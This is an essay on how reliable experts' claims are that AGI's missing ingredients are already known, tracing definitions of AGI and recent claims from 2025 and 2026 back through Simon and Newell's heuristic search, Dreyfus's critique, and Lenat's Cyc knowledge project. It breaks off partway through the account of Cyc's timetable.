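# How reliable are experts' claims that the missing ingredients for AGI are already known?

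## What the claim says and how it can be checked

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. Researchers have tried to build it since the 1950s, and many of the leading ones have said at some point that the ingredients already existed, or that they knew what was missing. An ingredient here is any method, component or resource that the speaker thinks AGI requires, such as search, stored knowledge, learning from data, computing power or memory.

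Two recent statements illustrate the claim. In his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Ten months later Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start Safe Superintelligence, appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in an episode titled *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that the way people learn points to some principle of machine learning, and that he had "a lot of opinions" about it but could not discuss it in detail.

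Altman made a sufficiency claim, that the known ingredients are enough and what remains is engineering or scaling (larger models, more training data, more computing power). Sutskever made a gap claim, that something is still missing and he knows what it is. A sufficiency claim is wrong if building AGI turns out to require anything that was not on the list. A gap claim can be right that something is missing but wrong about what it is, because it is much easier to notice that machines learn worse than people do than to know why. Sutskever supported the claim that something is missing by arguing that people learn mathematics and programming well, although evolution can hardly have prepared them for either, so a better way of learning probably exists. He gave listeners no evidence beyond his word that he knows what is missing.

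Altman's and Sutskever's claims may be compatible, though they seem to conflict. Altman limited his claim to AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Sutskever thinks the traditional notion is too demanding, and told Patel that by its standard "a human being is not an AGI", because nobody starts out knowing every job and people learn most of what they need as they go. He wants a machine that can learn any job. OpenAI could know how to build a machine that can already do every job and still lack an ingredient of the one Sutskever wants.

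### What counts as AGI

Sutskever's account of where the term "AGI" came from explains some of the trouble. He says the term was a reaction to "narrow AI", such as the chess programs that could beat Garry Kasparov but do nothing else. People wanted the opposite, and the name caught on before anyone had said what would count as AGI.

At least three definitions of AGI were in use in 2026. The oldest is OpenAI's, which Time quoted beside Altman's statement: a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The definition is based on output. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, that the wording leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make "most".

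A second definition measures cognitive ability instead of economic work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard theory of human intelligence to identify ten equally weighted abilities, and assesses them with adapted versions of the tests psychologists use on people. AGI is a score of 100%, the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. A system that lacked only this ability would score 90%, however well it wrote software or did mathematics, and Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score does not predict automation. A system could therefore meet OpenAI's definition but not theirs, or the reverse.

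Two founders of Google DeepMind, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, define AGI differently. *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, from The Decoder, reports that Legg distinguishes two levels. His "minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, and his "full AGI" can do everything humans can, including developing new scientific theories. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported that Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. A system would pass if it could work out general relativity knowing only the physics of 1911. Most people would fail this test, so it is a demanding reading of "human level".

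In September 2026, on releasing the model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), noted that neither of them named a definition, a test or a threshold. Asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as a sign that the word had become marketing. Altman had described the term as extremely vague not long before, according to 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, an article on the Chinese site Huxiu.

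There is less dispute about what Astra could do. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office work. These scores are remarkable, and someone who counts performance on hard intellectual problems could reasonably say that AGI is here, but someone using OpenAI's standard of "most economically valuable work" would first want to see Astra do more of the office work.

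Others think AGI was reached years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argued with Peter Norvig in 2023 that language models were already general, because they could do things nobody had trained them to do, and he still holds that AGI came with language. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) contrasts his view with that of Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI research, who thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after reading far less than they do. Altman's claim was true but trivial by Agüera y Arcas's standard, because OpenAI had already built AGI when he wrote, but nobody has yet shown that it was true by Bach's.

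In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He judged it against five families of definitions, and it held only under those based on task performance. It did not hold under the psychometric definitions (the family that includes that of Hendrycks and colleagues) or those based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The economic definitions gave no answer without data on machines replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, some of which is now out of date. The best entry in the 2025 ARC contest, which tests skill at unfamiliar puzzles, scored 24%. On a later version, ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning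 between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the test, still declines to call Astra AGI.

Many definitions of AGI come from the companies that build the systems, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes, and each company tends to define the goal around what its own models do well. Aguilera Briones makes the fair point that a criterion is less fit to serve as a public standard if its author profits from it, but that this doesn't make it false. Google DeepMind researchers have also criticized the situation. Snyder, Goodman and colleagues (2026) wrote that the lack of a clear way to measure progress "fuels subjective claims", and proposed comparing machines with people on ten faculties.

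Each claim is best judged by the definition the speaker gave or clearly had in mind. If that definition is unclear and the verdict depends on which one is used, the assessment should say that the claim holds under one definition and remains open under another.

### Four questions

Four questions separate a good claim about ingredients from one that merely aged well:

1. Were the named ingredients part of what later worked?
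2. Were they enough?
3. Did results come when the speaker said they would?
4. What public grounds did the speaker have at the time?

Experts can fairly easily be right about the ingredients themselves, and the more loosely they name them, the easier it is. Almost any intelligent machine will use "learning." An expert who instead named "adjusting the connections of a many-layered network to reduce its errors on examples" and proved right deserves much more credit, because that might not have been part of the machine.

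Whether the ingredients were enough is harder to settle, because people disagree about what counts as a new one. Most of the gains of the early 2020s came from pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Companies then turned to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. This could be seen as more scaling or as something new, and Sutskever himself finds the boundary "a little bit ambiguous". The same problem arises with memory in the two ARC-AGI-3 results. Someone who thinks memory is the missing ingredient can point to the 37 points that Astra lost without the extra software, while someone who thinks the known ingredients are enough can answer that engineers supplied the memory and the points came back. The only way to avoid this problem is to judge the claim by the list the speaker gave at the time, without ingredients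 that supporters added later.

Altman said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, not that it had already done so. Building AGI later would not by itself prove him right, because the builders might have needed an idea that nobody had until 2026. In the same post, he wrote that there was "still so much we don't know", which is consistent with his claim only if none of the unknowns was an ingredient of AGI.

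Whether a prediction's timing is right depends on which event it dates. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from the moment when people use it widely and the moment when it shows up in productivity or employment. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right. The wording of a question matters about as much. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. The equivalent date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later, in 2116, though one might expect the two dates to be close. Many claims about ingredients include no date, so they can't be wrong about timing and shouldn't get credit for it.

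Public grounds are the support for a claim that an outsider could have examined when the speaker made it, such as a published experiment, a measured trend, or an argument with its steps laid out. Asking about them helps avoid judging the claim with hindsight. A claim can turn out true when nobody had good reason to believe it, and a listener learns little from lucky guesses about whether to believe the next claim.

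A claim can name a real ingredient and still be wrong about whether it is enough and how long success will take. Suppose, as an invented example, that an engineer announced in 1985 that dictation machines lacked only a large store of recorded speech, and that with it they would be in every office by 1990. She had published nothing, and said only that her laboratory results were very encouraging. Today's dictation programs do learn from huge stores of recorded speech, so she was right about the ingredient. But they also needed deep neural networks and much faster chips, and good dictation took decades. A history of the subject would probably still credit her with predicting it.

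### Confidence, and who is speaking

Calibration is the match between how sure people say they are and how often they turn out to be right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, because luck can strongly affect a short record. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent predictions at 70% confidence will get five or fewer right about 15% of the time.

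Experts' reliability in forecasting AGI is hard to check because AGI will arrive only once, if at all, and the only earlier AGI forecasts that have come due are ones that failed. Legg's forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 has a number and a date, but no single outcome can show whether 50% was the right figure. Altman says he is "confident" but gives no number, so nobody can score his claim. We can check how experts did on nearer-term questions about AI, though skill at those may not carry over to AGI.

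A domain expert has a research record in AI or another relevant field, such as cognitive science. An insider helps build the systems the claim is about and may know unpublished results. An outside critic judges the claim without working on those systems, and may or may not be a domain expert.

One person can be several of these, depending on the claim. Sutskever is a domain expert on any claim about machine learning, an insider on his own company, and, since leaving OpenAI, an outsider to its current models. Altman has an insider's access, but he runs OpenAI and does not do its research, so he knows about the ingredients largely through his staff. Ben Goertzel, who helped start the AGI field, is a domain expert but an outsider to Astra. He told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry's claims,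 drew up ten tasks with Miles Brundage and said that a system able to do eight would be strong evidence of generality. He also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, so critics have helped define the term too.

Insiders know more, but they usually have more to gain. An executive who says the missing ingredients for AGI are already known is also talking to investors. Critics usually have less money at stake, but they can benefit from a reputation for doubt. Inside access doesn't settle the question either. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come.

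## Reasoning as search: the founders' claims, 1955 to 1973

The founders of artificial intelligence were the leading experts of the 1950s, when hardly anyone else had written a program that did anything like reasoning. In August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues proposed a workshop for the following summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The four wanted to learn how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could solve, and improve themselves. They thought ten people could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in two months.

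The 1955 Dartmouth proposal claimed less than its reputation suggests. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 1*, call its predictions very wrong because nobody had completed any of the tasks by 2013. That seems harsh, since the four proposers had promised only progress on one task. But Armstrong and his colleagues also think the plan looked sensible in 1955. The proposers had a record of turning hard problems into simple models that worked, computers were already doing calculations that had required skilled people, and nobody yet knew that handling an English sentence would be harder for a machine than advanced mathematics.

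The proposers' riskier claim was about computing power. They conceded that the machines of 1955 might be too slow and small to simulate the brain's higher functions, but thought that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" and blamed their own inability to write good enough programs. The IBM 701, which one of the four had helped design, had about nine kilobytes of memory. Armstrong and colleagues point out that expecting intelligence from such a machine meant assuming that the brain wastes most of its processing.

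### Searching with rules of thumb

The one clear advance of that year came before the workshop. Stewart (1994), in *Omni Interview*, tells how Herbert Simon, an economist at Carnegie Tech in Pittsburgh, walked into his class in January 1956 and announced that he had built a machine that could think. Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had designed the Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs in formal logic. It worked by heuristic search, which is easiest to see in a puzzle that Simon and Newell (1971), in *Human Problem Solving*, gave to volunteers:

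```
  DONALD
+ GERALD
= ROBERT
```

Each letter stands for a different digit, and D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to give the other nine digits to the other nine letters. A person who tried them blindly, at five a minute, would need about a month. Many people finish in ten minutes, because they start with whichever column leaves the least choice:

1. In the right-hand column 5 + 5 makes 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over.
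2. In the column O + E = O, adding E has to leave O unchanged. E can't be 0, because T is, so E is 9, with a carry coming in and another going out.
3. The left-hand column is now 5 + G + 1 = R, so R is at least 7. It must also be odd, because the second column from the right makes it by doubling L and adding 1. E has taken 9, so R is 7 and G is 1.
4. The third column from the right doubles A to get 9, which takes a carry, so A is 4. For the carry to exist, L must be 8.
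5. Only 2, 3 and 6 are left. N + 7 has to end in B with a carry, so N is 6 and B is 3, which leaves 2 for O.

"Start with the most constrained column" is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that cuts down the search. Heuristics generally aren't guaranteed to work, and a bad one can lead the solver away from the answer.

Chess shows why a solver needs them. A player usually has about 30 legal moves. A program that looks at every move and every reply examines B<sup>D</sup> lines of play, where B is the number of choices at each turn and D is the number of turns it looks ahead. Two turns give 900 lines, four give 810,000 and eight give about 656 billion. According to *Deep Blue*, a page of IBM's company history, the chess computer of that name examined 200 million positions a second in 1997. At that speed, searching eight turns ahead takes 55 minutes and searching ten takes 34 days. A machine thirty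 times as fast could search only one turn further in the same time. Simon and Newell put the size of the whole game at perhaps 10<sup>120</sup>.

In 1957 their group found a more general heuristic, means-ends analysis, and built it into their General Problem Solver program. The program compared the current state of a problem with the goal, picked out a difference, and applied an operation that reduces differences of that kind. Newell and Simon's *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976) illustrates this with the equation AX + B = CX + D. The goal has X alone on the left, so the CX on the right is a difference, and subtracting it from both sides removes it. Subtracting B and dividing by A − C removes the remaining differences, so the solver reaches the answer without guessing.

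Simon and Newell came to see search as the core of all thought. They believed that people think slowly, one step at a time, and can keep only about seven items in mind. People can't try every possibility, yet they prove theorems and play chess, so Simon and Newell concluded that they must search selectively. The Logic Theorist, which could do little more than read, write, store and compare symbols, found proofs after exploring about 50 branches, where the number of branches in a blind search would have had hundreds of digits. Simon and Newell called this a "demonstration of sufficiency" and said it suggested, but did not prove, that thinking requires nothing else. Their evidence was narrow. By 1971 they had tested the theory in detail on only three tasks (chess, logic and letter puzzles like the one above), all of which have exact rules.

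### Simon's ten years

In November 1957 Simon gave a talk, written with Newell, to a society of operations researchers, who use mathematics to help organisations make decisions. Computers had mostly handled problems that someone could state in numbers. Simon argued that heuristic programs opened the way to the vaguer problems executives face, such as drafting a sick-leave policy. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints much of the talk, including the claim that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Simon expected them to handle every kind of problem the human mind does "in a visible future". He also called these very strong assertions and warned that there were still very few successful programs, and his examples included one that could tell an O from an A.

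He then made four predictions for the next ten years.

The first prediction was that a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it. History of Information's *Kasparov Loses to Deep Blue* dates the defeat of the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, to 11 May 1997, thirty-nine and a half years after the talk, although the match was not for the title. Simon noted that he had been off by a factor of four, according to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*.

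Simon also said that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1996 a program settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question open since the 1930s. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a 1997 mailing-list post, matched this result to the prediction. By that match, the prediction came true 29 years late, or later still if the Robbins problem is too minor to count as important.

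Simon also predicted that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in the style of Palestrina, and a judge Simon considered competent had found the result interesting. The 1997 post identified nothing that met the prediction. Simon didn't say which critics, or how many, had to accept the music, so even now nobody can give a firm date for when the prediction was met.

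The last prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs. A great many theories could count as qualitative statements about programs. In their Turing lecture, Newell and Simon reported that such models dominated the study of problem solving and long-term memory, which is a real success but falls well short of "most theories in psychology".

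Some listeners objected to the forecasts at once, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein mention heavy criticism from both psychologists and mathematicians. The mathematician Richard Bellman, in *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958), a letter to the journal that printed the talk, sarcastically offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism" that told them never to make negative predictions. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Reply*, took him to be calling their forecasts "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered each charge. None of the four forecasts had clearly come true by November 1967, so Bellman was right about the dates.

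### Two famous quotations, and what Minsky did say

Two other sentences from the period are often cited as examples of hype. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources and found that both need correcting.

Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". The surrounding passage is about which jobs people would still have in 1980, and Simon expected them to keep an advantage in work on rough ground, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have meant human-level AI at all. This is a good reason not to quote the line alone, but the forecast was still wrong. Simon's argument was about comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties gain by dividing the work even when one of them is better at everything.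 He could therefore expect people to keep many jobs and still mean that machines would be technically able to do them, which they were not in 1980.

The other sentence comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and decades later told an interviewer that Darrach had made it up. Nobody seems to have produced a copy of the rebuttal, but Darrach was an unreliable reporter. He called Alan Turing "Ronald", and he wrote that Shakey, a robot at Stanford, could explore the moon for months without instructions when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, one of Shakey's researchers, said that Darrach had described demonstrations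 that never took place. What Minsky told Darrach remains uncertain, so the quotation shouldn't be used as historical evidence.

Minsky put a similar view in print himself. In 1961 he wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime. He was 33 then and died in 2016. In 1967 he was firmer, convinced that "within a generation" few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation from 1967 ended in the 1990s, when a computer could beat Kasparov but none could hold a conversation, and most of the intellect was still well outside the machine's realm.

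Minsky also shared the Dartmouth view of hardware. At a 1961 panel discussion he said it was still possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match people in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone is 2.9 million times as fast as a 704.

### The people who disagreed

At the same panel, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, responded to Minsky's bets about the 704 by asking, "Will I live so long?" Pierce said he was no expert on computers, and neither Minsky nor John McCarthy, another of the Dartmouth proposers, could persuade him.

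Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was harder to dismiss because he had also signed the Dartmouth proposal. He told the panel that efforts to simulate thought had met with only "qualified success", and that recognising patterns or translating languages might take a different type of computer, in which groups of components would perform each function together and no single component would have an easily described job. This was a good gap claim, since today's neural networks do spread each function over many units, although they run on digital computers, which Shannon thought might have to be replaced. He gave no date. In 1963 he expected nothing spectacular from imitating nerve cells within a decade or two, which was right, but he also expected "remarkable advances" from heuristic programming over the same period, which was too optimistic.

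In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, written for RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) compared the field's promises with its results and found the same pattern everywhere, with quick success on easy cases followed by a stall. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves in October 1960. Five government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation without getting good translations. Herbert Gelernter, who built a program that proved theorems in geometry, had written in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen.

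Dreyfus thought this was because programs, unlike people, can't notice what matters before they start searching. One of Simon's chess players began his analysis by remarking that he *noticed* an undefended rook. The look of the whole board drew his eye there without his checking every piece, and only then did he start counting out moves. A program has to find that starting point by search, so it either examines too much or follows a crude rule that misses things. The problem is worse outside games, because there is no complete list of what might matter. Someone betting on a horse normally considers its age, jockey and record, but occasionally the horse's allergy to goldenrod decides the race.

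Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons, and that the field mostly ignored or misread him. I would add only that Dreyfus's account of why fixed rules fail on everyday problems describes what later happened to such rules.

Dreyfus went much further, concluding that digital computers could not handle everyday language, riddles or ill-defined problems at all, and could handle chess only to a small extent. Muehlhauser reads "digital computer" in such passages as shorthand for a computer running the programs of the day, but Dreyfus also wrote that machines able to do these things "could not be digital computers". Digital computers now translate, solve riddles and win at chess. Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert found "nothing but muddle" in the argument that machines could play checkers but not chess, in an angry reply reproduced in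 Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, and he was right about chess.

By the 1970s some of the founders had become more cautious. McCarthy had set up Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim, as a younger colleague later described it, of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In 1977 he told a reporter that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He said it would take between five and 500 years. He thought an ingredient was missing but did not claim to know what it was. The range was so wide that it could hardly be wrong, but it honestly reflected how little anyone knew.

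The optimists probably never spoke for the whole field. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The first group had been proved wrong by 1992. The second group's forecast period ended in 2022, so they were right only if the early large language models count as human-level. The most pessimistic group, also the largest, did best. The survey didn't ask respondents how confident they were, so it can't show whether they were well calibrated. The 1973 Lighthill report gave the British government grounds for cutting most university AI research.

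### How much of the claim survived

The founders had better public evidence for their claims than many who came after them. They published their programs, including how the Logic Theorist worked and that it had proved 38 of the 52 theorems they gave it. But there were also public reasons for doubt. Dreyfus pointed out that the logician Hao Wang had written a program that used no heuristics and proved all 52 in under five minutes. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, the best game-playing program of the time, didn't imitate human thinking either. Muehlhauser guesses that if he had read about the question in the 1960s, he might have believed Simon and Minsky after fewer than 15 hours, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40.

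Search was a real ingredient. Deep Blue relied on alpha-beta search, which abandons a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one already examined. *Deep Blue (Chess Computer)* notes that many chess programs still use this method. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of Go, a game with far more possibilities than chess. AlphaGo also used search, with neural networks selecting which moves to examine.

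Newell and Simon had backed selective search, however. They thought a program should be as selective as a grandmaster, who seldom explores more than a hundred branches, and in their Turing lecture they called brute force a "much less promising" route to good chess. Simon denied that Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, had refuted this view. Simon and Seirawan (1997), in *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, stressed that IBM's team had also improved the machine's knowledge of chess, and that it followed only four or five branches at each turn on average. Eight turns at five branches each come to about 390,000 lines, against 656 billion for a full search. That is selective for a machine, but still thousands of times more than a grandmaster examines. One of Deep Blue's builders later told Scientific American that nobody then had a clear idea how much a large data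 set would help, and that the hardware couldn't have supported large networks.

Newell and Simon were among the first to say where search fell short. Their theory explained how people search once they have set up a problem, but not how they set it up. They gave the example of arranging a knockout tennis tournament for 109 players with the fewest matches. Someone who searches through the possible draws will never finish, but the answer is 108 as soon as one sees that every match eliminates one player and 108 players have to go. Simon and Newell admitted in 1971 that they had only "fragmentary and conjectural" ideas about where such a change of view comes from. In almost all of the executives' problems in the 1957 talk, the difficulty was also in setting the problem up.

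Their studies of chess masters suggested that search also lacked a master's ability to recognise familiar patterns on the board and know how to respond to each one. Newell and Simon estimated in 1975 that a program would need about 50,000 of these patterns to play at that level. By then they thought any system able to match human experts would probably need very large stores of knowledge.

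## Knowledge as the missing ingredient: expert systems and Cyc

Newell and Simon came late to the idea that a machine needs a large store of knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, had been acting on it since 1965, when he and his Stanford colleagues began Dendral, a program that worked out a molecule's structure from the fragments it broke into. Dendral searched through possible structures, using chemists' rules about which bonds usually break to keep the search short. People came to call such programs expert systems. In the 1980s Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat, a younger Stanford computer scientist, went further, concluding that knowledge was the main thing machines lacked. Lenat spent the rest of his life trying to write that knowledge down.

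### Two rules and an engine

An expert system has a list of facts about the case at hand, a list of if-then rules, and an inference engine, a general-purpose program that applies the rules to the facts. The first rule below comes from *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), an article about Lenat's new project. The second is invented to go with it.

1. If a doctor asks a patient "Do you have X?" and the answer is yes, conclude that the patient has X.
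2. If the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, conclude that the patient may have meningitis.

Suppose the patient says yes to fever and a stiff neck. The engine compares these answers with the "if" part of every rule. Rule 1 matches each answer, so the engine adds to its list of facts that the patient has a fever and a stiff neck. Rule 2 now matches, and the engine adds possible meningitis. Many engines can also work backwards. They start from the question of whether the patient has meningitis, find rule 2, and prompt the doctor to ask about the two symptoms.

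The engine contains no medical knowledge, and with other rules it could assess loans or plan deliveries. Almost all the skill therefore has to come from the rules, which "knowledge engineers" collected by interviewing specialists.

The first major commercial success was R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Customers ordered computers as lists of parts, and R1 checked whether each list was complete and worked out how the parts should fit together. By 1986 it was saving Digital an estimated $40 million a year, according to the textbook figures that Muehlhauser quotes. By 1988 Digital was using 40 expert systems. The chemicals company DuPont had 100, which together saved it about $10 million a year.

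Most people who sold expert systems promised only programs for narrow jobs. Muehlhauser found that the excitement of the early 1980s was about the profits from such programs, and that after about 1973 few experts spoke of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The later collapse of many expert-system companies is therefore weak evidence about claims to know the ingredients of AGI, because few of those companies had made such a claim.

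Some researchers expected the boom to end badly. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale opened a panel discussion by describing a worst case in which, within five years, the big government programmes would fail, the start-ups would go under, nobody would fund anything connected with AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said that some people called this the "AI winter". John McDermott, who had more reason than most to be pleased with expert systems, was on the same panel. Much of the worst case came true. The market for Lisp machines, the expensive special computers on which many expert systems ran, collapsed in 1987, and money for the field became much scarcer. The panel's warning was about expectations and funding, and it was based on the narrowness of the programs, which anyone who used them could see.

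### What the rules left out

Rule 1 gives the wrong answer whenever a patient lies, mishears or forgets. According to Lenat and colleagues, builders would respond to an embarrassing diagnosis by adding an exception that listed things patients might lie about, such as illegal drugs or insanity in the family, and they would have to revise the list whenever social attitudes changed. The rule seems sensible to us because we already know what doctors, patients and interviews are, but the engine processes them only as labels. Lenat and colleagues pointed out that the program would run exactly the same if the rule read "if the result of F083(A,B,C) was D, then conclude F002(B,C)".

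Builders called such systems brittle. Lenat liked to describe a medical program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles because he had truthfully reported reddish spots.

Lenat had met a similar problem in his own research on heuristic search. Yuxi Liu, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote the fullest history of that work, *Cyc* (2025), using papers, interviews, web pages and lecture recordings from four decades. Lenat's 1976 program, the Automated Mathematician, began with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics for combining them and judging the results. It arrived at the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), but then stopped producing good ideas and got stuck on trivial arithmetic. Its successor, Eurisko, could also invent new heuristics. In 1981 Eurisko helped Lenat design a fleet of 96 ships,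 most of them slow and heavily armoured, that won a tournament of the space-battle game Traveller. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%. Eventually Eurisko also stopped producing good ideas.

Lenat concluded that people don't get stuck as the two programs did because they can draw analogies from an enormous stock of everyday knowledge, and that a program would need the same stock before it could learn much on its own. But his evidence was equally consistent with the programs having stalled because their learning method was poor, in which case more knowledge would only have delayed the stall.

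### A gap claim with a threshold

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) presented the Knowledge Principle as one of the main findings of AI to date. According to this principle, a program can do a complex task well only if it knows a great deal about the world in which it operates. Their Breadth Hypothesis is that intelligent behaviour in unexpected situations also requires falling back on increasingly general knowledge and drawing analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. For example, a doctor who has run out of medical rules might think of an infection as an invading army and try to contain it.

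For each hypothesis, Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed a threshold beyond which they expected a qualitative change in a program's intelligence. This is better than most gap claims because it names the missing ingredient and suggests testing it by adding knowledge until the change comes. The test's weakness is that if the change doesn't come, the experimenter can always say the threshold must be higher.

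In the longer 1991 version they also proposed the "Knowledge Is All There Is" hypothesis, which holds that intelligent behaviour requires no sophisticated, as yet unknown control structure. This extended their claim that knowledge was missing into a claim that adding it would be enough.

McCarthy read a draft of the 1987 paper and wrote to both men. He expected it to be a substantial contribution, but he thought the Knowledge Principle as stated was too weak to be interesting, because researchers had always accepted that programs need knowledge of their subject. His main worry was whether new kinds of knowledge would fit into the old systems. Mycin, an expert system for diagnosing infections, had no representation of events happening over time and no rule stating that bacteria are organisms. McCarthy asked whether its builders could add these or would have to start again on a new foundation,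 and whether everything would then need rewriting every five years.

McCarthy also gave them a puzzle. Suppose a system has two unconnected files of knowledge, one about horses and one about children's birthday parties, and somebody proposes bringing a horse to a party to give rides. Is the horse suitable for children of that age? Should the others watch while each child takes a turn? What should happen if a child is frightened? Neither file contains the answers. He thought combining the files would clearly take logic or something equivalent, and he found nothing about this in the draft.

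### Writing down common sense

In 1984 Lenat joined MCC, a research consortium in Austin that American companies had formed partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. There he started Cyc, whose name comes from "encyclopedia", to put the knowledge that people share but seldom mention into one program. Lenat and his colleagues assumed that "AI has for many years understood enough about representation and inference" to do this, and that nobody had yet sat down to do it. They called the assumption both humble and brash, and conceded that they might fail in some ways.

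An example from McCarthy shows how much knowledge goes unstated: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader knows that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death, though neither fact is stated. To reach the same conclusion, a program needs to store the knowledge that people react only to events they know about, that they have to be alive to know about them, and that news of famous people travels, especially to their enemies. If Napoleon's barber had died on the island, nobody would expect Wellington to have heard, because the barber wasn't famous.

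Cyc was meant to fix brittleness by connecting every term in a rule to this general knowledge. Anyone entering rule 1 would have to record that a doctor's interview question is a kind of query, which is a kind of two-way communication, and that answering it involves remembering. The general entry for communication already listed conditions for success, such as that the listener understands and the speaker wants to communicate. The entry for remembering required the memory to be accurate. Cyc could collect these conditions and negate each one to produce a list of ways rule 1 could fail, without anyone having to think of them in advance. The patient may have misunderstood the question, not wanted to tell the truth, or remembered wrongly, and the doctor may have misunderstood the reply.

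The 1985 timetable had two main phases:

- By 1988 a small group would encode 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia by hand, one for each distinct type of article, together with the common sense needed to understand them.
- From 1988 to 1993 between 10 and 50 lightly trained people would add the other 30,000 or so, mostly by copying the entry for a similar article and editing it. Somebody adding Britannia metal would start from pewter.

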